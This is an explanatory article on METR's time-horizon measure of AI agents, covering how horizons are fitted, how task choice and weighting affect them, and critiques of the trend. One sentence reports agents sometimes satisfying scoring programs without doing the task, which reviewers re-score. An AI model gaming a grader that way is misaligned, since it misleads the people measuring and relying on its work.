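# How the choice of tasks shapes the measured time horizons of AI agents

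## How a time horizon is calculated from a set of tasks

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take people. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and runs it step by step. An agent with a time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software and research tasks, ran models released since 2019 on the same tasks, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached 110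 minutes. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Time horizons are appealing partly because they use human time to put very different models on one scale. An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, gives a percentage that means little outside that benchmark, and strong models soon solve nearly all of its problems. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page for general readers, notes that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The horizon also depends on the collection of tasks used, called the task suite, so it can change when the suite changes even if the agent stays the same.

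### Human times

METR bases the length of most tasks on how long people take to complete them. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agent. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of their n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's human time is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it better predicted the success of AI models. This makes the task lengths less comparable with ordinary averages, which METR (2026) estimated would be about 25% longer in a January note on the measure's limitations.

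The calculation leaves out failed human attempts. On the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 baselines succeeded. The defence is that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as boredom, lack of expertise, or a pay scheme that made it more profitable to give up early and move on to another task. Still, counting only successes makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half of the people succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

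If nobody succeeded at a task, or nobody tried it, an expert's estimate is used for its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's revised suite of January 2026. Both baselines and estimates are noisy. According to a March note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026), 80% of single baselines fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at two hours could therefore quite plausibly be a half-hour task.

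### From attempts to a success rate

The agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's more recent practice. A program, often a set of tests, automatically scores each attempt. Some programs return a fraction instead of pass or fail, and METR converts it to pass or fail using a threshold, usually the target score that the human had to reach. For a group of eight-hour machine learning tasks, where people did as well as they could in the time, the threshold is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

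Scoring each attempt as pass or fail, instead of giving fractional credit, shortens the measured horizon. With fractional credit, Kwa and colleagues (2025) got a horizon of nearly two hours for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The pass-or-fail figure for the same model is 56 minutes, in the table that METR (2026) published with the revised suite. Kwa and colleagues thought the fractional version was too generous, since an average score of 50% is easier to reach than matching a person half of the time. Before the scores are used, reviewers look for attempts in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and re-score them.

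An agent with a two-hour horizon tends to pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than pass each one about half of the time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts at the fitted success rates. The measured horizon therefore depends mainly on which two-hour tasks are in the suite, and more attempts at the same tasks would do little to make it more precise.

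### The curve and the horizon

Each task now has a human time, t, and a record of passes and failures for each agent. The next step is a logistic regression, which fits a falling S-shaped curve to one agent's results. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task of t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log2(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, a reflects the agent's general strength and b the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer: every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by b. The fitting procedure chooses the a and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. At p = 0.5 the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so a = b·log2(t), and the horizon is

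t = 2^(a/b)

For example, if b = 1 and a = 6.91, the horizon is 2^6.91, or 120 minutes. The same agent would succeed on 73% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 27% at four-hour tasks and 12% at eight-hour tasks. The same curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The odds at 80% are four to one, and log(4) is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b), here about 46 minutes. Real agents have flatter curves than this. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

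The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve instead. In METR's suite, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose more or less steadily with length below and above that range. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line did, mostly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Estimates also become unreliable once an agent's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

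Developers often write several variants of one problem, such as building a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one, and an agent that solves one variant will probably solve the others. METR calls such a group a task family. Its suite of about 230 tasks has about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then has a total weight of 16 × 1/4 = 4, compared with 1 for a task that has no variants.

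The square-root weighting is a compromise between two simpler options. If every task had equal weight, the family of sixteen would have sixteen times the influence of the single task, and the horizon would describe a task drawn at random from the suite. If every family had equal weight, the two would have the same influence, and the horizon would describe a task from a randomly drawn family. The square root does not seem to match any population that could be described independently. The choice makes little difference in practice, since METR's March note reports that dropping the weights changes results by less than 10%.

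### The doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by d doublings a month, the doubling time is 1/d months. For 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't guarantee that the points will fall on a line.

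The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon. If every human time in the suite were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the trend line would only shift upwards and its slope would stay the same. This is why ErnestScribbler's variations raised horizons by up to 47%, but none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Errors that differ between short and long tasks can distort the doubling time more, because strong models' horizons depend mainly on the long tasks and weak models' horizons on the short ones. One such error, which ErnestScribbler points out and the available data cannot rule out, is that METR may have assigned its better people to the harder tasks.

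Forecasts are more sensitive to the slope of the trend than to the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), which the trend would reach in about 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

### The task distribution

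A task suite is a sample meant to represent a wider population of tasks, called its task distribution. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon in terms of this distribution. For each human time t, they average the agent's chance of success over all tasks in the distribution with that human time. These averages form a success curve, which has to fall as t rises, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%. A time horizon is therefore defined only relative to a task distribution. Replacing the tasks with tasks from another distribution changes the quantity being measured, so two suites can give the same agent different horizons without either being wrong.

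METR accepts this. When it revised its suite in January 2026, it said the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and described the result as a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". In a note on limitations from the same month, it wrote that the distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined". Horizons can differ greatly between distributions. In the same note, METR reported that horizons on mathematics were fairly similar to those on software, while horizons on visual computer use, where the agent has to work from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

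The published confidence intervals only partly reflect the effect of task choice. METR computes them by repeatedly resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts from its suite, and recalculating the horizon each time. The spread, often a factor of two in each direction, estimates how much the horizon would vary between suites drawn from the same distribution of tasks, but not what it would be for a different distribution.

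A measured time horizon depends on which tasks developers write, which of those METR admits, and how the fit weights them. According to METR's note on limitations, its staff, like most makers of benchmarks, mostly write tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in a year or two, at a cost the staff can afford. METR admits a task only if it is self-contained, clearly specified, scorable by a program, and one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. The square-root rule used for weighting balances task families but ignores subjects, so the share of cybersecurity in the result depends on how many cybersecurity families people happened to write, how large those families are, and how long their tasks take.

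An invented example makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 2 hours on software tasks and 30 minutes on cybersecurity tasks, with b = 1 for both. One suite draws equally on the two subjects at every length, and another is three-quarters software at every length. The agent's success rates are:

| Human time | Software | Cybersecurity | Equal mix | Three-quarters software |
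|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 73% | 84% | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 88% | 50% | 69% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 12% | 31% | 40% |
| 4 hours | 27% | 5% | 16% | 21% |

With an equal mix of software and cybersecurity tasks, the agent's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of 60 minutes. With more software tasks in the mix, it falls to 50% at about 88 minutes, where the agent succeeds on 61% of software attempts and 17% of cybersecurity attempts. The horizon increases by nearly half, although the agent's ability on each type of task is the same.

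In a real suite, the shares of each kind of task will vary with task length. According to METR's March note, the kinds of task that are common at a given length have a lot of influence. Suppose the suite had only cybersecurity tasks up to an hour and only software tasks beyond. The agent's success rate would fall to 27% just short of the hour, then jump to 73% just past it. It would fall to 50% at 30 minutes and again at 2 hours, and the time horizon from a logistic fit would depend largely on how many tasks the suite had at each length.

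The mix of tasks also affects how fast the measured horizon grows. Suppose the software horizon of successive models doubles every 4 months and the cybersecurity horizon every 8. If each subject makes up half the tasks and success falls equally steeply with task length in both, the mixed horizon is always midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Its monthly growth is then the average of a quarter and an eighth of a doubling, so it doubles every 5.3 months. If three-quarters of the tasks are software, the mixed horizon at first doubles about every 4.4 months, and this doubling time falls towards 4 months as the gap between the two subjects' horizons widens.

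## The original suite of March 2025 and how its tasks were chosen

METR's first suite had 170 tasks from three sources, and METR used it to calculate horizons for models released from 2019 to November 2025. Kwa and colleagues took 97 of the tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR had built earlier, and seven from RE-Bench, METR's 2024 test of machine learning research. They wrote the other 66, short tasks called software atomic actions (SWAA), for their paper because early models such as GPT-2 fail all longer tasks.

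| Source | Tasks | Human time | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97, in 46 families | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine learning research |
| SWAA | 66, in 5 families | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work, such as picking the right file or completing a word of code |

HCAST stands for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. Its easiest tasks involve looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and its hardest, such as fixing a subtle bug in the machine learning library PyTorch, take experts several hours. All the tasks can be done by typing commands in a text terminal. HCAST's developers mostly wanted realistic tasks, and expected people with a few years' experience in the field to be able to solve them. Many benchmark makers instead look for the hardest problems they can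 find.

RE-Bench supplied the eight-hour tasks that an agent passes by matching an average human score. The people whose scores were averaged could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the pass mark.

In one HCAST software engineering task, with a human time of 56 minutes, the participant gets data in one JSON layout (JSON is a text format for structured data) and example files that show another. The participant has to infer the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them.

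One machine learning task from RE-Bench starts with a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of words, have been matched to the wrong pieces. The participant tries to restore as much of the model's original performance as possible, either by working out how the embeddings were reordered or by training the model further. A program then measures how well the repaired model predicts a test set of web text.

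Filan and David Rein, who led METR's work on HCAST, discuss the cybersecurity example in the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The task uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and the participant has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Published attacks break the standard version, so the solver has to know which attack is suitable and adapt it. Rein thought that METR had only an estimate of the task's length, and said that the task depends more on expertise than on a long series of steps. Two tasks that take humans the same time can therefore be hard for different reasons.

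### Why these subjects, and why these conditions

METR chose software, machine learning and cybersecurity partly because the catastrophic risks it worries about most depend on AI systems being good at them. Rein told Filan that METR also chose them because developers were concentrating on these subjects and because programs can check the results, which is much harder to do for a summary or a short story. He accepted the objection that AI systems are worse at work that developers neglect, so the suite overstates their general ability. He replied in part that if the developers' methods are general, they should carry over to other subjects once there is a commercial reason to apply them, but he considered it an open question how far they do.

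METR sought tasks from outsiders through *Bounty*, a call that it replaced with newer guidance in March 2024. It offered to pay three times the estimated cost of having a person do the task, plus a bonus for qualities such as covering a neglected ability. A task that would take a $100-an-hour engineer ten hours would earn its author $3,000, or perhaps $4,500 with the bonus. METR wanted tasks of at least six hours, some of them over 20. It expected to make easier variants by adding guidance or dropping requirements, which is one way task families arise.

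The call preferred self-contained tasks, in which everything the agent needs is on one virtual machine and nobody has to supervise or play a part. This makes the tasks cheap to run and keeps their difficulty stable, since a task that needs the live internet gets easier if somebody posts a solution. It also makes the human times more meaningful, because the time a task takes depends heavily on who does it if the task relies on inside knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some small jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

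Clear specification is meant to ensure that a failure reflects a lack of ability. METR was worried about ambiguous instructions, missing files, unintended shortcuts, and scoring programs that reject a correct answer because of its format. It accepted a task only after someone other than the author had worked through it. Kwa and colleagues say that people completed every task in the final suite at least once, though some of them were METR staff, whose times did not count as baselines.

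The call was less strict about automatic scoring, and said that a careful manual rubric was better than an unreliable program. By March 2025, however, every task in the suite had a scoring program. Scoring by hand would have been a lot of work, since eight attempts at each of 170 tasks make 1,360 results per model.

METR also wanted tasks that models had not memorised and that caused agents to fail in different ways. If most of the tasks depended on one skill, a small improvement in that skill could produce a sudden jump in the results.

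METR applied these preferences with some flexibility. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) concedes that METR assembled its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria. Money also limited the choice. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, and had spent over $150,000 on timing people alone. The contributor also complained that nobody had completed the contributed task under METR's timed conditions, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by the contributor's own tester, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Removing all the tasks with estimated times made almost no difference to the contributor's forecasts, possibly because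 models in early 2025 failed most of these tasks whatever their exact length.

### What the conditions leave out

Kwa and colleagues list several features of real work that the suite mostly lacks. No task involves cooperating or competing with another autonomous agent. Few tasks involve a scarce resource, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and the environment usually changes only when the agent acts on it. Automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, which leaves less room for judgement about what would be useful. No task requires a mouse. The suite also leaves out whole occupations. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks hardly touch the skills they need.

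Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of "messy" work, such as limited resources, unstated scoring criteria and real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas they thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. However, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner tasks. This is some evidence that messiness affects the level of the horizon more than its growth, but the comparison is between fairly clean tasks and slightly less clean ones.

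### Success by source

The average success rates for some of the models in the paper are:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 99% | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | not run | 65% | 40% |

Each source helps distinguish models from a different generation. SWAA distinguishes only the early models, up to GPT-3.5, while RE-Bench starts to help only with o3. For the models in between, almost all of the information comes from HCAST.

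Claude 3.7 Sonnet is ahead of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HCAST but behind both on RE-Bench. The seven RE-Bench tasks made up half of the suite's 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so machine learning research had a large share in the results for the longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that removing RE-Bench left their results largely intact, though only the newest models were solving any of its tasks at the time.

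These figures are averages by source. The paper compares subjects more informally, sorting task families by the expertise required and comparing older models with newer ones. The newer models were especially far ahead in training machine learning models, reverse engineering compiled programs, and "capture the flag" contests, which are security exercises where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function while using probes sparingly.

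### Did a few trainable tasks decide the results of 2025?

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong essay from December 2025, argued that the plot of horizons against release dates could not support the conclusions people were drawing from it. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but only 14 of the 170 tasks had human times in that range, and most of those were cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and AI companies train their models on these kinds of work. A company could therefore raise its models' horizons, even without meaning to, by buying or generating more such exercises. The essay added that the logistic curve makes a steady exponential trend almost inevitable. It concluded that the plot shows progress on what companies concentrate on, and that this progress will probably not generalise to other work.

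The count of 14 comes from METR's published data. The 14 tasks of eight hours or more are a separate set. The range is also about right. On the first suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes by METR's later calculation, GPT-5 had 138, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 173. Claude Opus 4.5 then went past four hours. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR agreed that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem.

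Tasks outside those 14 also helped decide the horizons, because the logistic curve is fitted to every task in the suite. An attempt constrains the curve in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. For a task at the agent's horizon, p(1 − p) is 0.25. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a typical steepness (b = 0.6), it is still about 0.18 for half-hour and eight-hour tasks, so each of these counts for roughly 70% as much as a two-hour task.

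This only helps if the curve has the right shape, and it fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results badly. The model solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The critic suspected that Anthropic, the model's developer, had avoided training it on hacking for safety reasons. If so, the choice of subjects shortened the model's horizon, whereas gaming would have lengthened it. One commenter on the essay recalculated the horizons using only tasks close to the horizon in length. The confidence intervals got wider, but the overall trend was much the same.

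The critic thought that a company could make a significant difference to its agent's horizon by training on exercises that helped it solve one or two more tasks. A rough calculation gives a smaller effect for one or two tasks and a large one for a whole subject. Fourteen tasks between one and four hours are seven per doubling of human time. In a suite with this density from 1 minute to 16 hours and equal weight for all tasks, an agent with a two-hour horizon and b = 0.6 should solve 5.6 more tasks if its horizon doubles to four hours. Each extra task that it learns to solve every time therefore adds about 13% to the horizon, and two add 28%, which is well within the published uncertainty. Five more tasks, perhaps all from security contests, would add about 86%. METR's down-weighting of large families would reduce this if the five were variants of one problem, but not if they were separate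 problems of the same kind.

The claim about the tasks' subjects is less certain than the count, because the critic could not tell which HCAST tasks were among the 14 and instead read the descriptions of all HCAST tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long. METR staff who replied did not dispute the critic's description. One of the paper's authors put the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of a list of reasons why people overrate time horizons.

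There is good reason to think that companies train on similar tasks. According to the critic, OpenAI has openly said that it targeted such skills in its Codex models. METR does not deny the general point. In its 2025 comparison of subjects, METR noted that running and scoring a benchmark task usually costs little, so developers can easily raise their models' scores with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Automatic scoring therefore made the suite affordable but also made its tasks easy to train on. According to the January note, any task that a program can score can serve as a training environment, so a benchmark that did not overestimate real-world performance at all would need more realistic environments than the companies themselves build.

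It is harder to establish whether this training distorts the horizons. The simplest distortion would be memorisation, and the HCAST contributor tested for it. METR labels each HCAST task by how far its problem and solution have spread, from fully private to easy to memorise. Using only the fully private tasks, the contributor at first projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2039, about a decade later than with all the tasks. METR staff pointed out that the filter had also removed the very short tasks, and therefore the early models. With those tasks and models restored, the delay shrank to half a year when extrapolating the whole trend and two years when extrapolating the trend since GPT-4o.

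Memorisation therefore does not explain the long trend, though it could account for part of the recent speed. But the test is weak, because only 32 of the 170 tasks passed the filter. By METR's estimate, this alone widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3, and among private tasks under an hour it is hard to see that longer ones are harder.

A model can also get better at a type of problem without having seen that particular problem. In 2026 *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for signs of this in METR's data. GPT-5.4 rated each HCAST and RE-Bench task on about 25 yes-or-no features, including whether it resembled the tasks that companies train on and whether it was purely software engineering. The analysis then checked whether four recent models did better on tasks with a given feature than their fitted curves predicted. Only one feature, whether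 known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a significant effect, and it was barely significant on one of three measures.

This is some evidence against the critic, but it is weak, because the confidence intervals were wide and one model's yes-or-no ratings are a coarse measure. The comparison is also relative to each model's own curve. If training had raised success on nearly all of the suite's tasks, the curves would have shifted too, and the comparison would have missed the effect.

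The critic's point about the logistic curve has held up worst. A METR employee replaced the curve with a different function that fitted many models badly, and the horizons still grew exponentially. The employee attributed the trend to the suite's tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and the models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. The critic largely accepted this. Another commenter observed that converting scores to horizons still strongly affects the results, since Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of the suite and o3 about 66%, yet Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was around three times as long. A METR author replied that a doubled horizon need not feel twice as useful, and guessed that it might speed up long tasks by only about 1.2 times.

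METR's main defence is that it never claimed the precision the critic attacked. It published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. According to the January note, the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and readers should look instead at the slope over six years, which a few tasks cannot move much because the times humans need for the suite's tasks span a factor of about 10,000.

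That is a fair answer to the complaint about 14 tasks, but it is less useful for judging the recent trend. On the first suite, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 109 days for models released since 2024, and the 109-day figure depends on the longer tasks. The error bars also don't account for the suite's mix of subjects, because METR calculates them by resampling its own suite.

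The remaining objection is that companies' training may distort the trend. If training multiplies the horizon by a constant factor on tasks that a program can score, the doubling time is still right. If that factor grows each year, it accounts for some of the measured growth. METR says in its comparison of subjects that it does not know which is the case. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth since 2024 may come from reinforcement learning on agents' results, and that this could be a one-time gain, after which growth would slow.

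## The very short tasks that place early language models on the trend

The six-year slope that METR regards as its firmest result begins with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, three OpenAI models that could do almost nothing on HCAST. A logistic fit gives no usable horizon for a model that fails every task, because a shorter horizon always fits the failures better and the estimate moves towards zero. The results can only place the horizon below HCAST's shortest tasks, which take people about a minute.

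In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues first left out the early language models and measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. They found that horizons doubled about every six months, but only two of the nine models dated from 2023, and without those two the doubling time fell to about three months. Because extrapolating from such data is very unreliable, they extended the record back to earlier models by adding SWAA, which lowered the shortest human time in the suite from one minute to under two seconds.

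### The 66 tasks and their human times

In three of SWAA's five task families, the model answers multiple-choice questions. It picks a file with a certain property, decides which team at a company should look into an alert, or chooses how to respond to a request. In one file question, it must pick the file most likely to contain a password from credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe. In another, which takes people three seconds, it must pick the shell script, run.sh, from four files called "run" with different extensions. In the fourth family, the model completes a single word of code. In the fifth, it does simple arithmetic, sometimes in a word problem about software.

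Easy benchmarks already existed, such as GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Kwa and colleagues wrote the new SWAA questions because they wanted steps that software engineers actually take and that also occur inside the longer tasks. But METR conceded in its January note on limitations that SWAA is a worse benchmark than GSM8K.

The team wrote 71 questions before running any model on them, and developed the prompt on a separate set of practice tasks. It then dropped five questions that more than one human tester had answered incorrectly. Writing the questions before seeing model results matters because, with only 66 short questions, a team that knew which ones GPT-2 fails could have moved the first point on the plot a long way by choosing which to keep.

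METR's usual way of timing people adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds of overhead, which would be longer than a two-second task itself. For SWAA, METR staff with relevant expertise answered the questions in a purpose-built web application. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. They had one try at each multiple-choice question, to prevent guessing, and could keep trying at the others until they got them right or gave up. METR collected four timings for each multiple-choice question and three for each other question. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, so the bias that failed attempts cause on long tasks is small for SWAA. But much of the human time on a three-second task must go to reading the question and clicking, so the time depends on the length of the question as well as the difficulty of the decision.

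### Models that could not act as agents

For SWAA, models answered from a simple prompt with a few worked examples, without using tools or carrying out a sequence of steps. On HCAST and RE-Bench, a model has to issue commands in the format the scaffold expects, and GPT-3 struggled to do this. In one transcript, it used the wrong format immediately after being reminded of the right one. Its score of zero on HCAST therefore partly reflects trouble using the tools.

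GPT-2's context window is too short for METR's scaffold to work. Kwa and colleagues did not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks. Instead, they gave it a score of zero on each, because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on them. They report that excluding these zeros has a negligible effect on the results.

OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR ran the closest available models, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent. METR plotted their results at the release dates of the originals. If the replacements are somewhat better than the originals, the early points are too high and the true growth was a little faster than measured.

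| Model | Release date on the plot | Success on SWAA | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 40% | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 65% | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 95% | 36.3 seconds |

The success rates are from Kwa and colleagues, who give GPT-2's horizon as two seconds. The more precise horizons are from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course web page that copies METR's data. The copy seems accurate, because a line fitted to its figures for the 17 models with the longest horizon at release gives a doubling time of 196 days, the same as METR's own figure for the first suite.

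All three horizons are measured less directly than their decimal places imply. GPT-3.5 passed nearly all of the SWAA tasks, which take up to 30 seconds, and almost none of the HCAST tasks, which take at least a minute and mostly more than four. Its success rate must cross 50% somewhere in between, where the suite has hardly any tasks, so its 36-second horizon depends heavily on the shape of the logistic curve.

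GPT-2's result is also uncertain because the logistic curve does not account for lucky guesses. A model that knows the answers to one in five four-option questions and guesses on the rest would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%, which is GPT-2's average on SWAA, although SWAA is not all multiple choice. Kwa and colleagues judged that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change the paper's results.

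### How much the early models weigh in the trend

About half of the growth on METR's plot happens at time horizons below four minutes. The table shows this with the first and last model of each period. The figures for GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) come from the January 2026 task suite, for which METR reused the old values of the three early models.

| Period | Growth in horizon | Doublings | Months | Months per doubling |
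|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 6.7 | 49 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 to 320 minutes | 6.5 | 32 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 seconds to 320 minutes | 13.2 | 81 | 6.1 |

These doubling times are calculated from two endpoints rather than a fitted trend, so they ignore every model in between, and an error in either endpoint changes the result. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the last two rows would become 5.2 and 6.3 months. Starting from 2019 instead of GPT-4 still lengthens the average doubling time from about five months to about six, because it includes the early models.

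In a least-squares fit, a model's effect on the slope is proportional to how far its release date is from the average. GPT-2 came out about five years before the average date of the 17 models in the fit, most of which date from 2024 and 2025. It alone accounts for 43% of the total squared distance from the average date, and the three early models together account for 73%.

METR says in the January note that it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon, measured on a handful of quiz questions, is half a second or three seconds. This is roughly right, even with that much leverage. Refitting the line with GPT-2 at half a second changes the doubling time from 196 days to 178, and putting it at three seconds changes it to 199. If GPT-3.5's horizon were really two minutes, the doubling time would be 202 days. The errors are large relative to the horizons, but the line spans 13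 doublings, so an error of one or two doublings at one end does not change its slope much.

Leaving out SWAA has a larger effect. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks alone, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 172 days for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with 207 days for the whole suite over all six years. They treat the two figures as agreeing because the gap is within the margin of error, but that margin is wide, so the agreement is weak evidence for one steady trend across the whole period. The comparison does show that including the early models slows the measured trend.

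Short tasks also affect the horizons of the newest models. Dropping SWAA changes recent horizons by less than 10%, according to METR's March note, but failures on easy tasks in general can matter far more. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost certainly succeed on tasks of a few minutes, so each failure there flattens the whole fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The effect was substantial only for this model, which was close to the limit of the suite.

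### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

From GPT-4 onwards, horizons climbed through the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks are about equally hard for AI. Their main model comes from item-response theory, a statistical method for scoring standardised exams that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together from which students answered which questions correctly. Here the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each system has one ability score, each task has one difficulty score, and the odds of success depend on the difference between them. METR bases a task's difficulty only on how long it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian also use the AI systems' results to estimate difficulty, and fit a smooth curve that relates it to human time. The curve is the same for all the systems, and its slope can vary, but difficulty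 never falls as human time increases.

The model allows individual tasks and whole task families to be harder or easier than the curve predicts. It also accounts for the tendency of an agent's repeated attempts at the same task to have the same outcome. To get a system's horizon, Nguyen and Fithian average over this variation and find the human completion time at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

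Under METR's straight-line assumption, with a typical steepness of b = 0.6, going from a 2-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes 3.9 doublings and raises the log-odds of success on every task by 2.3, enough to turn a 50% chance into 91%. If difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a much smaller gain in ability produces the same increase in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian illustrate this with two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes. The two systems' success rates are closer together at every task length than those of systems separated by other jumps on the plot.

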